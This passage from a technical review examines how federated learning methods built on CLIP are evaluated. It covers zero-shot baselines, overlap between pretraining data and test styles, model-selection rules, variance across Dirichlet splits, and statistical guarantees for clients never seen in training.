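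Label skew at β = 0.5 had almost no harmful effect in this study. Text prompts scored 87.58% without skew and 87.39% with it, while image prompts did slightly better with skew. The paper uses a single random seed, so differences this small are not informative. Many other tests use β = 0.1, which is a much stronger skew.

Liang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which clients have no labels and train on the classes that CLIP predicts for their images. They compared their own method, FedUR, with eight baselines, which combine four federated prompt methods with two rules for choosing which predictions to trust. FedUR evens out the predicted classes across clients and averages only the image prompts, so each client keeps its own text prompts. The tests without label skew have one client per domain, and those with label skew have three. Accuracies are in per cent.

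| Image set | Label skew | Zero-shot CLIP | Combinations below zero-shot | Lowest combination | FedUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | None | 80.15 | 1 of 8 | 79.95 | 82.33 |
| Office-Home | β = 0.1 | 80.15 | 1 of 8 | 72.30 | 83.47 |
| Office-Home | β = 0.05 | 80.15 | 2 of 8 | 75.49 | 83.17 |
| DomainNet | None | 86.92 | 1 of 8 | 81.55 | 88.59 |
| DomainNet | β = 0.1 | 86.92 | 6 of 8 | 67.10 | 88.75 |
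| DomainNet | β = 0.05 | 86.92 | 7 of 8 | 64.81 | 89.09 |

On DomainNet with both label and domain skew, most combinations made CLIP less accurate than it was zero-shot. Without the zero-shot column, their accuracies of 65% to 86% would look ordinary. Wrong predicted labels probably caused much of the drop, so these results do not show that the same methods would fail with true labels. FedUR never fell below the zero-shot baseline, but it led by only 1.7 to 3.3 points.

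The zero-shot baseline is only useful if it is measured on the same test images as the method being evaluated. Zero-shot CLIP scores 86.92% on DomainNet in Liang and colleagues' work, 73.66% in Wang and colleagues' and 59.08% in *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation*. The highest figure comes from ViT-B/32, which has coarser patches and is usually weaker than the ViT-B/16 behind the other two. Prompt wording can shift accuracy a little, but a gap of 28 points must come mainly from the choice of classes and images. Liang and colleagues probably used a subset similar to that of Ma, Cheng and Xu, who report 87.68% on ten DomainNet classes.

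### Can the scores on Office-Home-LDS be compared with these?

On Office-Home-LDS, FedAvg scored 70.14%, and 83.99% with artificial embeddings. The 82.32% for CLIP without further training and the 88.09% for the best prompt method come from tests that share only the encoder with the FedAvg tests, so the scores are not directly comparable.

| | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
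| CLIP version | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
| What clients train | A new classifier on image embeddings | Text prompts, image prompts or both |
| Clients | 4, one per domain | 8, two per domain |
| Label skew | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
| Test images | 4,679 | Probably 3,113 |
| Zero-shot baseline | None for this set | 82.32% |

The last test size is inferred from the zero-shot accuracies, which are consistent with test sets of 484, 872, 887 and 870 images in the four domains, or about 20% of each. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, and the four-point gap between 83.99% and 88.09% does not show which method is better.

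The zero-shot score allows a more limited inference, because it depends only on the test images and the wording of the prompts. If both test sets are random samples of the same four domains, their zero-shot averages should differ by only about a point by chance. Zero-shot CLIP would then score roughly 82% on Office-Home-LDS, with FedAvg about 12 points below it and the artificial embeddings about two points above it. A single evaluation run could replace this estimate.

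Other results from Ma and colleagues make the estimate plausible. On Tiny-ImageNet, where they do report the baseline, zero-shot CLIP scores 63.67%. FedAvg on frozen features scores higher at β = 0.5 (70.08%) and β = 0.3 (67.65%) but lower at β = 0.1 (60.10%) and β = 0.01 (53.03%). The artificial embeddings raise the score at β = 0.01 to 64.27%, which is 11 points above FedAvg but only 0.6 above zero-shot CLIP, so the method mostly recovered the accuracy lost by replacing the text encoder with a new classifier.

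### Sketches in the pretraining data

Holding out the sketches in a leave-one-domain-out test excludes them from the federated training but not from the pretraining. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers study the question with LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images used to train similar models.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, ambiguous images or "renditions", which include sketches, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. At a threshold with 98% precision, the classifiers identified 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, as renditions. The figure for ImageNet, on which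 earlier models were pretrained, was 0.4%.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets, including five DomainNet domains.

| Pretraining images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88 | 21.98 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 |
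| Random sample of the collection | 37.62 | 40.66 |

Replacing some natural training images with renditions almost doubled accuracy on renditions and left accuracy on natural images unchanged. Because the number of images and the training procedure stayed the same, the renditions must have caused the gain. A model trained only on natural images still learned something about drawings, though much less than one would expect from the usual CLIP scores. The effect was stable across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

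An earlier study had removed only the training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Training on sketches of other dogs can help a model classify a test sketch of a dog even if it never saw a copy of that sketch, so finding no duplicates does not establish that a style is new to the model.

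Resemblance to pretraining images is an imperfect guide to which test images are easy. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP-type models on some domains and tested them on others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. The similarity between the image's embedding and that of a sentence naming its correct class, measured before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero where this second similarity was low and nearly perfect where it was high. A style can thus be common on the web and still include many images that the pretrained model never learned to connect with the right word.

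### Proposals for fairer tests

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet with its class labels and compared training only the last layer with fine-tuning the whole network. On unseen Office-Home domains, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%), although it makes less use of the training domains. On PACS, both methods reached about 97% on photographs, but on sketches last-layer training reached 45.9% and full fine-tuning 77.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on domains that resemble ImageNet comes mostly from the pretraining.

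They mention another possible explanation for their evidence. Fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, so training only the last layer may score higher even without any overlap. However, this advantage disappeared when they started from MoCo-v2, a network pretrained on images without labels. On Office-Home, MoCo-v2 scored 43.4% when they trained only the last layer and 57.3% with full fine-tuning.

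They recommend starting from self-supervised or random weights. They re-rank ten algorithms using two self-supervised networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. RSC rises from seventh place to second with both. Fishr falls from third to eighth with the ResNet-50 and to sixth with the ViT-B/16, both below ordinary training. SWAD is first in every ranking. The new rankings also test each model on more than one domain in the larger datasets, so the weights are not the only change. The rankings based on self-supervised weights agree better with those based on random weights (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60) than the old ranking does (0.26).

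The recommendation fits frozen-feature tests better than prompt learning, which needs a text encoder. Training from scratch is impractical for most of the image sets here, since Yu and colleagues consider PACS and VLCS too small for it. Self-supervised ImageNet weights seem the best compromise for a held-out sketch domain, because ImageNet contains few renditions.

More recent proposals keep CLIP and change the test.

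- **Remove the overlap.** *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) measures how far pretraining data and robustness tests overlap, and argues for cleaning the data before testing.
- **Test on what CLIP has not learned.** Teterwak and colleagues split five standard image sets by the similarity between image and correct class. On the poorly matched images every method did badly, and recent methods did no better than older ones. On the well-matched images, some methods even beat a model trained on the target domain. Anyone who builds such a split must watch for wrong labels, because a mislabelled image also matches its label poorly.
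- **Make the test larger.** *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) finds the usual sets too small to evaluate CLIP and adds one sampled from ImageNet. This helps with scores near 100% but not with overlap, since web collections are full of ordinary photographs.
- **Make the test harder.** *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) calls for more diverse and difficult data, on the grounds that leakage often compromises the evaluation of pretrained models.

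All of these come from centralised research. Splitting the test images by their match with CLIP would be easy to adopt in federated tests, because it needs no change to the clients.

### The case for testing with CLIP anyway

Developers building a classifier today will start from the best pretrained model they can get, so a test that forbids this evaluates a system they would not deploy. Teterwak and colleagues call CLIP pretraining the more realistic setting, and Yu and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest weights available. It does not matter to a hospital whether its classifier learned to handle a new scanner from other hospitals' data or from web data.

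Testing with a pretrained model can show how well the finished system works, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know whether a new federated algorithm is responsible for the result. A realistic test would also use images like the deployer's own. Clipart is common on the web, and stained tissue from one particular laboratory presumably is not, so a good result for CLIP on clipart is weak evidence that it will work well on tissue slides.

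Researchers still dispute whether overlap only raises all the scores or also changes which method looks best. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released the models needed to test this. An experimenter could start the same federated methods from two encoders, one pretrained only on natural images and one whose pretraining data included 13 million renditions, using the same DomainNet clients and test images. Each method would need to be run from each encoder with an even split and a split at β = 0.1, both with sketches held out and with sketches present among the clients. Photographs would serve as the control, since the two encoders score about the same on natural images.

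If the ranking of methods and the accuracy lost to label skew were similar for both encoders, CLIP-based tests would be a sound way to choose a method, even though their scores are too high to describe performance on a new style. If the ranking changed, the published rankings would partly reflect how well each method preserves what CLIP learned in pretraining. Both encoders are much weaker than OpenAI's, so either result would apply to stronger models only if it held for encoders of several sizes. Meanwhile, a zero-shot result on the same test images takes one evaluation run and no training, and it would show how much of each score came from training on the clients' data.

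## Choosing the model and drawing the split

Two teams can start from the same encoder, use the same image set and still report different gains over the zero-shot baseline. Federated training produces a new model in every round and for every choice of settings such as the learning rate, and each team reports only one of these models. The split of data across clients is also one random draw out of many. Either the choice of model or the choice of split can change accuracy by more than the few points that separate many published methods.

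### Three rules for choosing a model

Developers usually try several settings and keep the model that does best on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. This works because the validation images resemble the test images. When the test images have a new style or class mix, the developer has no such set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that some researchers working on unseen domains did not say how they had chosen their settings, so nobody could rule out that they had used the test data. They built DomainBed, a test bed with seven image sets and nine algorithms, and compared three rules for choosing settings.

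- **Seen-domain validation:** set aside part of every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on these images. This assumes that the test images resemble the training images.
- **Held-out validation domain:** leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings that do best on average on the missing domain, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that training and test domains come from one larger population of domains. Bai and colleagues use a cheaper version with one fixed validation domain.
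- **Test-domain validation:** choose on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They allowed each algorithm 20 looks, one per setting, and no choice of the best training step.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Plain training minimises the average error on the pooled images, while IRM also optimises for features that suit every domain. In Colored MNIST, a two-class set of tinted digits, the link between colour and class varies by domain.

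| Rule | Plain training, average of 7 sets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Plain training, Terra Incognita | Plain training, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 47.2 | 67.5 |
| Held-out domain | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 67.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 52.7 | 67.1 |

A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain but plain training on the seen domains would report an 18-point gain for IRM on Colored MNIST, and 6.5 of those points would come from the difference in selection rules. When all algorithms used the same selection rule, whichever rule that was, none beat plain training by more than one point on average.

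The model-selection rule matters much more on some image sets than on others. On Office-Home, moving from seen-domain to test-domain validation changed the nine algorithms' accuracies by at most 0.8 points. On the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita, the same change raised all nine by 3.0 to 6.3 points. Class proportions and image backgrounds differ strongly between cameras, so the model that scores best on the seen cameras is apparently often not the best for a new camera. This is only one image set, but it is the closest to a natural combined shift.

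Later researchers found the same mismatch. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), models with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain. The proposed explanation is that misleading correlations in the validation set influence which model is chosen. Garg and colleagues complain that many domain adaptation methods use labelled target data to choose their settings, though they are supposed to work without target labels. Yu and colleagues validate on seen domains because this leaks no information about the test domain, but they doubt that it is the best rule. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses this approach, reserving 20% of each training domain for model selection.

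### The best model depends on the class mix

Model selection can also go wrong when only the class proportions change. Suppose an experimenter has two models and a validation set with equal numbers of cats and dogs.

| Model | Cat recall | Dog recall | Validation, half cats | Test, 90% cats | Test, 90% dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.915 | 0.635 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

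B scores 2.5 points higher than A on validation. On a test with 90% cats, A scores 11.5 points higher than B, and A is better whenever cats make up more than four sevenths of the images. An experimenter who records each model's recall on each class can work this out in advance for any class mix. A new image style can also change which model is better. If A recognises only 70% of cats in sketches and the other recalls do not change, A scores 0.69 on sketches with 90% cats and B scores 0.80. Reweighting the validation recalls therefore corrects for the change in class mix but not for the change in images.

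In federated tests, the validation images usually come from the clients, so they have the same gaps as the clients' training data. Office-Home-LDS has training and test sets but no validation set. If a team sets aside some of each client's images, and the clients have alarm clocks almost only as clipart, the validation score will not show whether a model recognises painted alarm clocks. The recipe leaves about three quarters of the training images unassigned to any client, and these do include painted alarm clocks. Selecting a model on them would amount to test-domain validation, because they have nearly the same mix of classes and styles as the test set, but it would at least avoid selecting and scoring on the same images.

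### Two draws at the same β

A Dirichlet split is random, so two draws with the same concentration give different clients. *FedGPS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by running the same methods on five splits of CIFAR-10 among ten clients, all drawn with concentration 0.1. Half of the clients took part in each of 500 rounds. The table gives accuracies in per cent for five of the methods.

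| Method | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.21 | 79.13 | 80.63 | 68.62 | 65.86 | 75.69 | 7.99 |
| SCAFFOLD | 82.39 | 80.78 | 79.08 | 71.83 | 68.43 | 76.50 | 6.05 |
| FedProx (penalises distance from the global model) | 86.13 | 83.12 | 82.37 | 76.62 | 68.81 | 79.41 | 6.85 |
| CCVR (recalibrates the classifier with artificial features) | 84.30 | 83.28 | 83.20 | 76.57 | 74.72 | 80.41 | 4.42 |
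| FedGPS (the authors' method) | 90.31 | 88.45 | 87.78 | 85.06 | 82.04 | 86.73 | 3.23 |

FedAvg's accuracy is 18 points higher on its best draw than on its worst. SCAFFOLD beats FedAvg on three draws and loses on two, so a team that used a single split could honestly report either result. Among the 13 methods with results on both the first and the fifth draw, CCVR rises from tenth to third, and FedInit, which changes the starting point of local training, falls from fourth to ninth. FedGPS and VHL, which both give every client the same artificial data, take the first two places on all five draws.

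On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, FedAvg scored between 92.1% and 92.7% on four draws and 85.6% on the fifth. A team that used only three of these five draws, picked at random, would miss the low one 40% of the time.

Repeated training on one saved split does not measure this variation. In the FedGPS experiments, changing only the training seed moved scores by about 2 points. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points between draws and 2 points between training runs on the same draw, and a team has enough computing time for 15 runs. Training 15 times on one split gives a standard error of 0.5 points by the usual formula, but the actual uncertainty in estimating accuracy at β = 0.1 is 8 points. Five draws with three runs each reduce this to 3.6 points, and 15 draws with one run each reduce it to 2.1. Additional draws are therefore a better use of computing time than additional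 runs on the same draw.

Skew can make results less predictable without making them worse on average. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) reports that, for language models, the average final loss hardly changed between an even split and a Dirichlet split with concentration 0.5, but the spread between seeds grew about tenfold.

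### Comparing methods on the same draws

The standard deviations in the CIFAR-10 table are so large that all the methods seem to overlap, but most of that spread is common to all of them because a hard draw is hard for every method. The remedy is to run every method on the same draws and analyse the differences between methods. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) describes a careful version, in which each seed fixes the split, the starting model and the sequence of participating clients for all methods.

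With five draws, a 95% interval for the average difference d̄ is

d̄ ± 2.776 · s / √5

where s is the standard deviation of the five differences. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) uses this formula, which assumes roughly normal differences, and makes no adjustment for testing many methods at once. Applied to the CIFAR-10 table, it puts SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg at 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 3.7, so the data do not show which is better. FedProx's advantage is 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.9. It is positive on every draw, although it is only about half as large as the standard deviation of either method.

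Small gains often fail such a check. In *MedFL-Stress* (2026), a study of brain tumour segmentation across hospitals, the best method's lead over FedAvg on five matched seeds had a p-value of 0.436. According to the study, a single seed can mislead in either direction.

The published Office-Home-LDS files make matched comparisons easy, because everyone who downloads one from Hugging Face trains on the same clients. But each β has only one published draw, so the variation between draws can't be measured from these files, and a difference in results between β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 may be partly due to chance. In a combined test, the draw also determines which classes are tied to which styles and how much data each client has. At β = 0.1, the Art client would receive about 425 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 77 across draws.

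### What β leaves open

The same β also describes different degrees of unevenness when the number of classes or clients changes. If M shares come from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration β, two random images fall into the same share with probability

(1 + β) / (1 + Mβ)

For a class divided among N clients, M = N, and the formula gives the chance that two images of that class are at the same client. When there are many clients, each client's class mix is roughly a Dirichlet draw over the C classes, so setting M = C gives the approximate chance that two images at one client show the same class.

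| M (clients or classes) | Even split | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 65 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

At the same β, one client usually has most of a class when there are four clients, but a class is spread over about ten clients when there are 100. In a ten-class test, a client's labels are about as varied as an even mix of two classes, while in a 65-class test they are about as varied as an even mix of seven. The experimenter would need β ≈ 0.013 to make a client in the 65-class test as concentrated as one in the ten-class test. These estimates of variety fail when there are only four clients, as in Office-Home-LDS, where a client's labels are about as varied as an even mix of 20 classes.

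The FedGPS experiments show both effects, although other things changed too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FedAvg's standard deviation between draws was 1.54 points instead of 7.99, probably because random variation averages out over more classes, though the network was also larger. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10% of which took part in each round, FedAvg averaged 46.69% and SCAFFOLD 60.48%. With ten clients, they were less than a point apart.

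The draw could also explain the 11-point gap on Office-Home between the FedAvg results of Ma and colleagues and those of Berardini and colleagues if scores there vary between draws as much as on CIFAR-10, but not if they vary as little as on CIFAR-100. Running a few extra draws on Office-Home would show which is the case.

The concentration can be ambiguous even within one paper. Yang, Zhang and colleagues write their split as Dir(αp). If p gives ten classes equal shares, as in the design of Hsu and colleagues, α = 0.1 means β = 0.01. If they divided each class among the clients, as most later experimenters do, α = 0.1 means β = 0.1. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* finds that results vary widely at concentrations between 0.1 and 0.3, and attributes this to differences in methods, models and the share of clients that take part.

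Kiyamousavi, Kraychev and Koychev (2023), in *FedSym*, propose measuring the clients that a draw actually produces. Their entropy balance is

−Σ_c p(c) log p(c) / log C

where p(c) is the share of class c at a client and C is the number of classes. It is 0 for a client with a single class and 1 for a client with equal numbers of all classes. On a split of CIFAR-10 among ten clients at 0.1, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.53, which corresponds to between 1.2 and 3.4 equally common classes. At 0.4 the range was 0.41 to 0.86, and at 0.8 it was 0.45 to 0.90, so a doubled concentration barely changed it. With one draw per value, FedAvg scored 62.48% at 0.7 and only 57.98% at 0.9, the supposedly easier setting.

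Kiyamousavi and colleagues therefore construct splits in which every client has exactly the same entropy balance, and FedAvg's accuracy then rises steadily from 11% to 72% as the balance increases. This makes entropy balance a better control parameter, but real hospitals do not all have equally varied patients. Entropy balance also cannot distinguish two clients that hold the same single class from two that hold different ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can, but like entropy balance it ignores style. A full table of image counts by client, domain and class lets readers calculate any such measure.

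### The best round or the last five

Ma and colleagues report the average accuracy over the last five rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report the best accuracy during training. If they evaluated the model on the test set after every round, choosing the best of 500 rounds is a form of test-domain validation with 500 test-set evaluations, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20.

Reporting accuracy from the best round favours unstable methods. Suppose two methods both level off at 75%, but their accuracy varies between rounds with standard deviations of 2 points and 0.5 points. If the last 50 rounds varied independently, the expected best would be 79.5% for the first method and 76.1% for the second. Neighbouring rounds are similar in practice, so the actual gains are smaller, but the method whose final model is less reliable still gains more. A developer without labelled test images also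 has no way to find the best round.

Averaging the last five rounds avoids this bonus, provided the experimenter fixes the number of rounds beforehand. But these rounds come from a single run on a single split, so their spread is no substitute for repeating the experiment with new draws or seeds.

### Unequal tuning

A new method has an advantage if its developers tune it carefully and run the older ones with default settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed how much careful training can improve a baseline. Their plain training reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, against 84.5% and 65.5% for the best earlier results in their comparison. They credit the gain to a larger network and stronger image distortions as well as the tuning. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits,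 which required training 45,900 networks. Their error bars therefore include the variation from the random search.

Ma and colleagues follow the benchmark of Huang and colleagues and list one fixed value for each baseline-specific setting. For SCAFFOLD, the server's learning rate is 0.25, so the shared model moves only a quarter of the way towards the clients' average in each round. This may be why SCAFFOLD scored 85.50% on PACS with CLIP features while the other six algorithms scored above 97%. Ma and colleagues chose the number of rounds so that more rounds would bring little gain, but a different learning rate might still have helped. If so, part of the improvement from their artificial embeddings on weak baselines would come from compensating for poor settings.

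The benchmark of Bai and colleagues contains a more drastic case. On PACS with 100 clients at λ = 1, FedADG's accuracy was 0.19 in the July 2023 version and 0.94 in the fuller version. FedAvg rose only from 0.88 to 0.95, so most of FedADG's improvement must come from changes specific to it, such as its settings or code. The first figure therefore reflects how FedADG was implemented and is not a reason to dismiss the method.

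An experimenter can limit the compute needed for fair tuning by giving every method, including FedAvg, the same number of trials on one draw of the split and then reporting results on other draws. With frozen features, this takes little compute.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Error that it prevents |
|---|---|
| The selection rule, the domains and class mix of the validation images, and every use of test labels | Crediting a method with a gain that comes from choosing on the test images |
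| Recall for every class and domain, with the number of test images | Choosing a model that is best only under the validation set's class mix |
| Scores on at least five draws of the split, with the same draws for every method | Mistaking one lucky or unlucky set of clients for the effect of β |
| Separate spreads for new draws and for new training seeds | Presenting training noise as the whole uncertainty |
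| The average difference from FedAvg on matched draws, with an interval | Dismissing a consistent gain because the raw spreads overlap, or accepting one that changes sign |
| The formula for the split, and whether the concentration applies per class or in total | Treating β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 as the same test |
| Image counts by client, domain and class, with the split files or the seed | Assuming equal difficulty at equal β, and overlooking discarded images |
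| The number of rounds, fixed in advance, and the average over the last few | Rewarding unstable methods for one good round |
| The range of settings, number of trials and final values for every method | Mistaking better tuning for a better method |
| The zero-shot baseline on the same test images, if the model is pretrained | Crediting federated training with what the encoder already knew |

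## What the results say about clients never seen

Repeating an experiment with new splits and seeds shows how much a score depends on chance within one image set. It gives little information about performance at a hospital that joins the federation next year, because every repetition uses the same few domains. How well a test supports claims about new clients depends much more on how many clients or domains it contains, and how they were chosen, than on the number of images.

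### Four domains are four observations

In the leave-one-domain-out test of Ren and colleagues, FedAvg averaged 82.15% accuracy over the four PACS domains and scored far higher on photographs than on the other three styles. If the 9,991 images were independent observations, the standard error of the average would be about 0.4 points, and the 95% interval would be 81.4% to 82.9%.

The images are not independent, because all the images in a domain share its style. With K domains of m images each, the variance of the average accuracy is

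τ²/K + σ²/(Km)

where τ is the standard deviation of accuracy between domains and σ is the standard deviation for a single image. In this example τ is about 7.2 points, σ is about 38 points and m is about 2,500. The two terms are 12.8 and 0.15, so the standard error is 3.6 points, nine times the naive figure. Doubling the number of images would leave it at 3.6. Four more domains with the same spread would reduce it to 2.5.

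With only four observations, the 95% interval for average accuracy over all styles extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 71% to 94%. The 95% interval for accuracy on one new style is wider, from 57% to 100%. Both are approximate because the four training runs share domains, so their scores are not fully independent.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all four PACS domains one time in eight. It would take at least six domains to bring that chance below one in twenty.

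These calculations also treat the domains as a random sample of image styles, but the curators chose photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, presumably because they look different and enough labelled pictures existed. Other kinds of image, such as the output of a thermal camera, had no chance of selection. The interval from 71% to 94% therefore describes a hypothetical population of styles "like these four", and there is no way to tell whether images from a particular hospital's scanner belong to it. If the model starts from a pretrained encoder, it may also have seen the held-out style during pretraining.

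Hand-picked domains can still refute the claim that a method works on every new style, because failure on a single domain disproves it.

### New images and new clients

Random sampling is more plausible when the clients are people, such as phone users, and there are thousands of them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* already considered such populations, and *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* treats the participating clients as a sample from one. The second paper uses a three-way split to measure the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap separately.

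1. Set aside some clients, for example 20%, and keep them out of training.
2. Set aside some images, for example 20%, at each remaining client.
3. Train on the rest, then measure accuracy on the training images, on the set-aside images and on the set-aside clients.

Earlier benchmarks typically used only one of the two data splits, so they could not show the participation gap. The table gives percentage accuracy on the four image tasks after federated training.

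| Image set | Clients | Training images | New images, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | Writers | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | Writers | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Groups of similar images | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Groups of similar images | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |

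The participation gap on digits is only 0.7 points, but the error rate is nearly three times as high for new writers (1.1%) as for new digits from familiar writers (0.4%). Central training on the same clients' pooled data still left participation gaps of 0.6 to 4.3 points. The gap therefore comes mostly from which clients contributed data, not from averaging weights.

When the experimenters split the EMNIST digits by class proportions, following Hsu and colleagues, label skew was greater than among real writers, but the participation gap almost disappeared. The gap was also minimal for label-based splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is probably because every simulated client draws its examples of a digit from the same pool, so a new client differs only in its class proportions and lacks the unfamiliar handwriting of a new writer. Holding out a few clients from an ordinary Dirichlet split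 therefore hardly tests generalisation to new clients.

To restore the gap without real clients, the paper clusters the embeddings within each class, then matches similar clusters across classes to form clients. Comparable per-class clustering would separate feature skew from label skew in the splits of Siomos and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the paper's method produced the gaps in the table.

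Training on more clients raised accuracy on new clients, and the gap between familiar and new clients tended to shrink. Part of this improvement could come from having more data, so the experimenters also compared models trained on the same total number of images. On the digits, they compared training on 5% of the clients with 128 images each to training on 80% of the clients with eight images each. The model trained on more clients did better on both familiar and new clients. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of clients on PACS, they only divided the same images more finely, which adds no new kinds of client.

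Accuracy also had a longer lower tail among new clients than among participating ones, so the paper recommends reporting the distribution across clients, such as its percentiles, along with the average.

These measurements date from 2021 and concern one shared model. *pMixFed* (2025) tested personalised models on clients that had never taken part in training, and two existing methods, FedAlt and FedSim, did poorly. The paper's own method was less accurate when only 10% of clients participated and improved as it trained on more. Personalised methods have an extra difficulty with new clients, which have no trained private layers.

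### A certificate for a second network

A participation gap is an estimate for one model and one sample of clients. Najafi, Sani and Farnia (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, derive guarantees instead. Their example is a developer who can test an app only on users in Hong Kong but wants to release it in New York.

The results model each client as a data distribution drawn from a meta-distribution μ, a probability distribution over data distributions. The client's images are drawn from its own distribution. The guarantee for new clients from the same network needs four assumptions.

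- The evaluated clients are independent draws from μ.
- Each client's images are independent draws from that client's distribution.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does.
- The model is fixed before the evaluation.

The last assumption fails if the evaluated clients also trained the model, because their errors are then likely to be lower than those of unseen clients, a difference called the participation gap. The abstract nevertheless describes measurements from the network of clients that trained the model. Developers would be safer certifying the model on clients kept out of training.

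Let ê_k be the error measured at client k on n_k images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every threshold t at once:

share of new clients with error ≥ t ≤ (1/K) Σₖ 1[ê_k ≥ t − s_k] + √( ln(2(K+1)/δ) / (2K) )

s_k = √( ln((K+1)/δ) / (2n_k) )

The sum is the share of evaluated clients whose error reaches the threshold, after allowing a margin s_k for the limited number of images at each client. The last term allows for the limited number of clients and comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution can lie from its population's.

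Suppose each of four clients has an error of at most 20% on about 1,170 test images, the average number per domain in Office-Home-LDS. At δ = 0.05, s_k is 0.04 and the last term is 0.81. The result is a certificate that at most 81% of new clients have an error of 25% or more.

Even with a sharper calculation, four clients are too few to support a strong claim about unseen clients. If an experimenter fixes one threshold in advance and all K clients pass it, then at 95% confidence at most 1 − 0.05^(1/K) of all clients would fail, which is about 53% for K = 4. The table compares the two calculations, and the right-hand column ignores errors in measuring each client.

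| Clients evaluated | Last term of the certificate | Share of clients that could still fail if all evaluated ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1, so no information | 95% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.69 | 39% |
| 48 | 0.28 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.3% |

For a second network with meta-distribution μ′, the certificate also requires an upper bound ε on the distance between μ and μ′. Najafi and colleagues give two versions of the certificate.

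The version based on f-divergences covers changes in how common each kind of client is. The server finds the weights on the evaluated clients that maximize the average error while staying within the allowed distance of equal weights. Suppose 90% of clients have an error of 10% and the other 10% have an error of 50%, so the average is 14%. Using the chi-squared divergence with ε = 0.25, and ignoring the sampling terms and a cap on the weights, the worst case raises the share of high-error clients from 10% to 25% and the average error to 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

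The reweighting version of the guarantee covers networks that contain the same kinds of clients as the first network in different proportions. Each combination of class mix and style must also have appeared in the first network. If no evaluated client has sketches, the guarantee does not cover clients with sketches.

The version based on the Wasserstein distance does allow new kinds of client. That distance is the smallest average distance data must move to turn one distribution into another. Each client reports its worst error over all distributions within a radius ρ_k of its own data, and the server chooses the radii that maximise the average error while keeping the average radius close to ε. This guarantee covers the average error but not the share of clients whose error is above a threshold. For combined shift, it also matters how the distance between labelled images is defined. A common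 definition puts images with different labels infinitely far apart, which allows new styles but no change in any client's class proportions.

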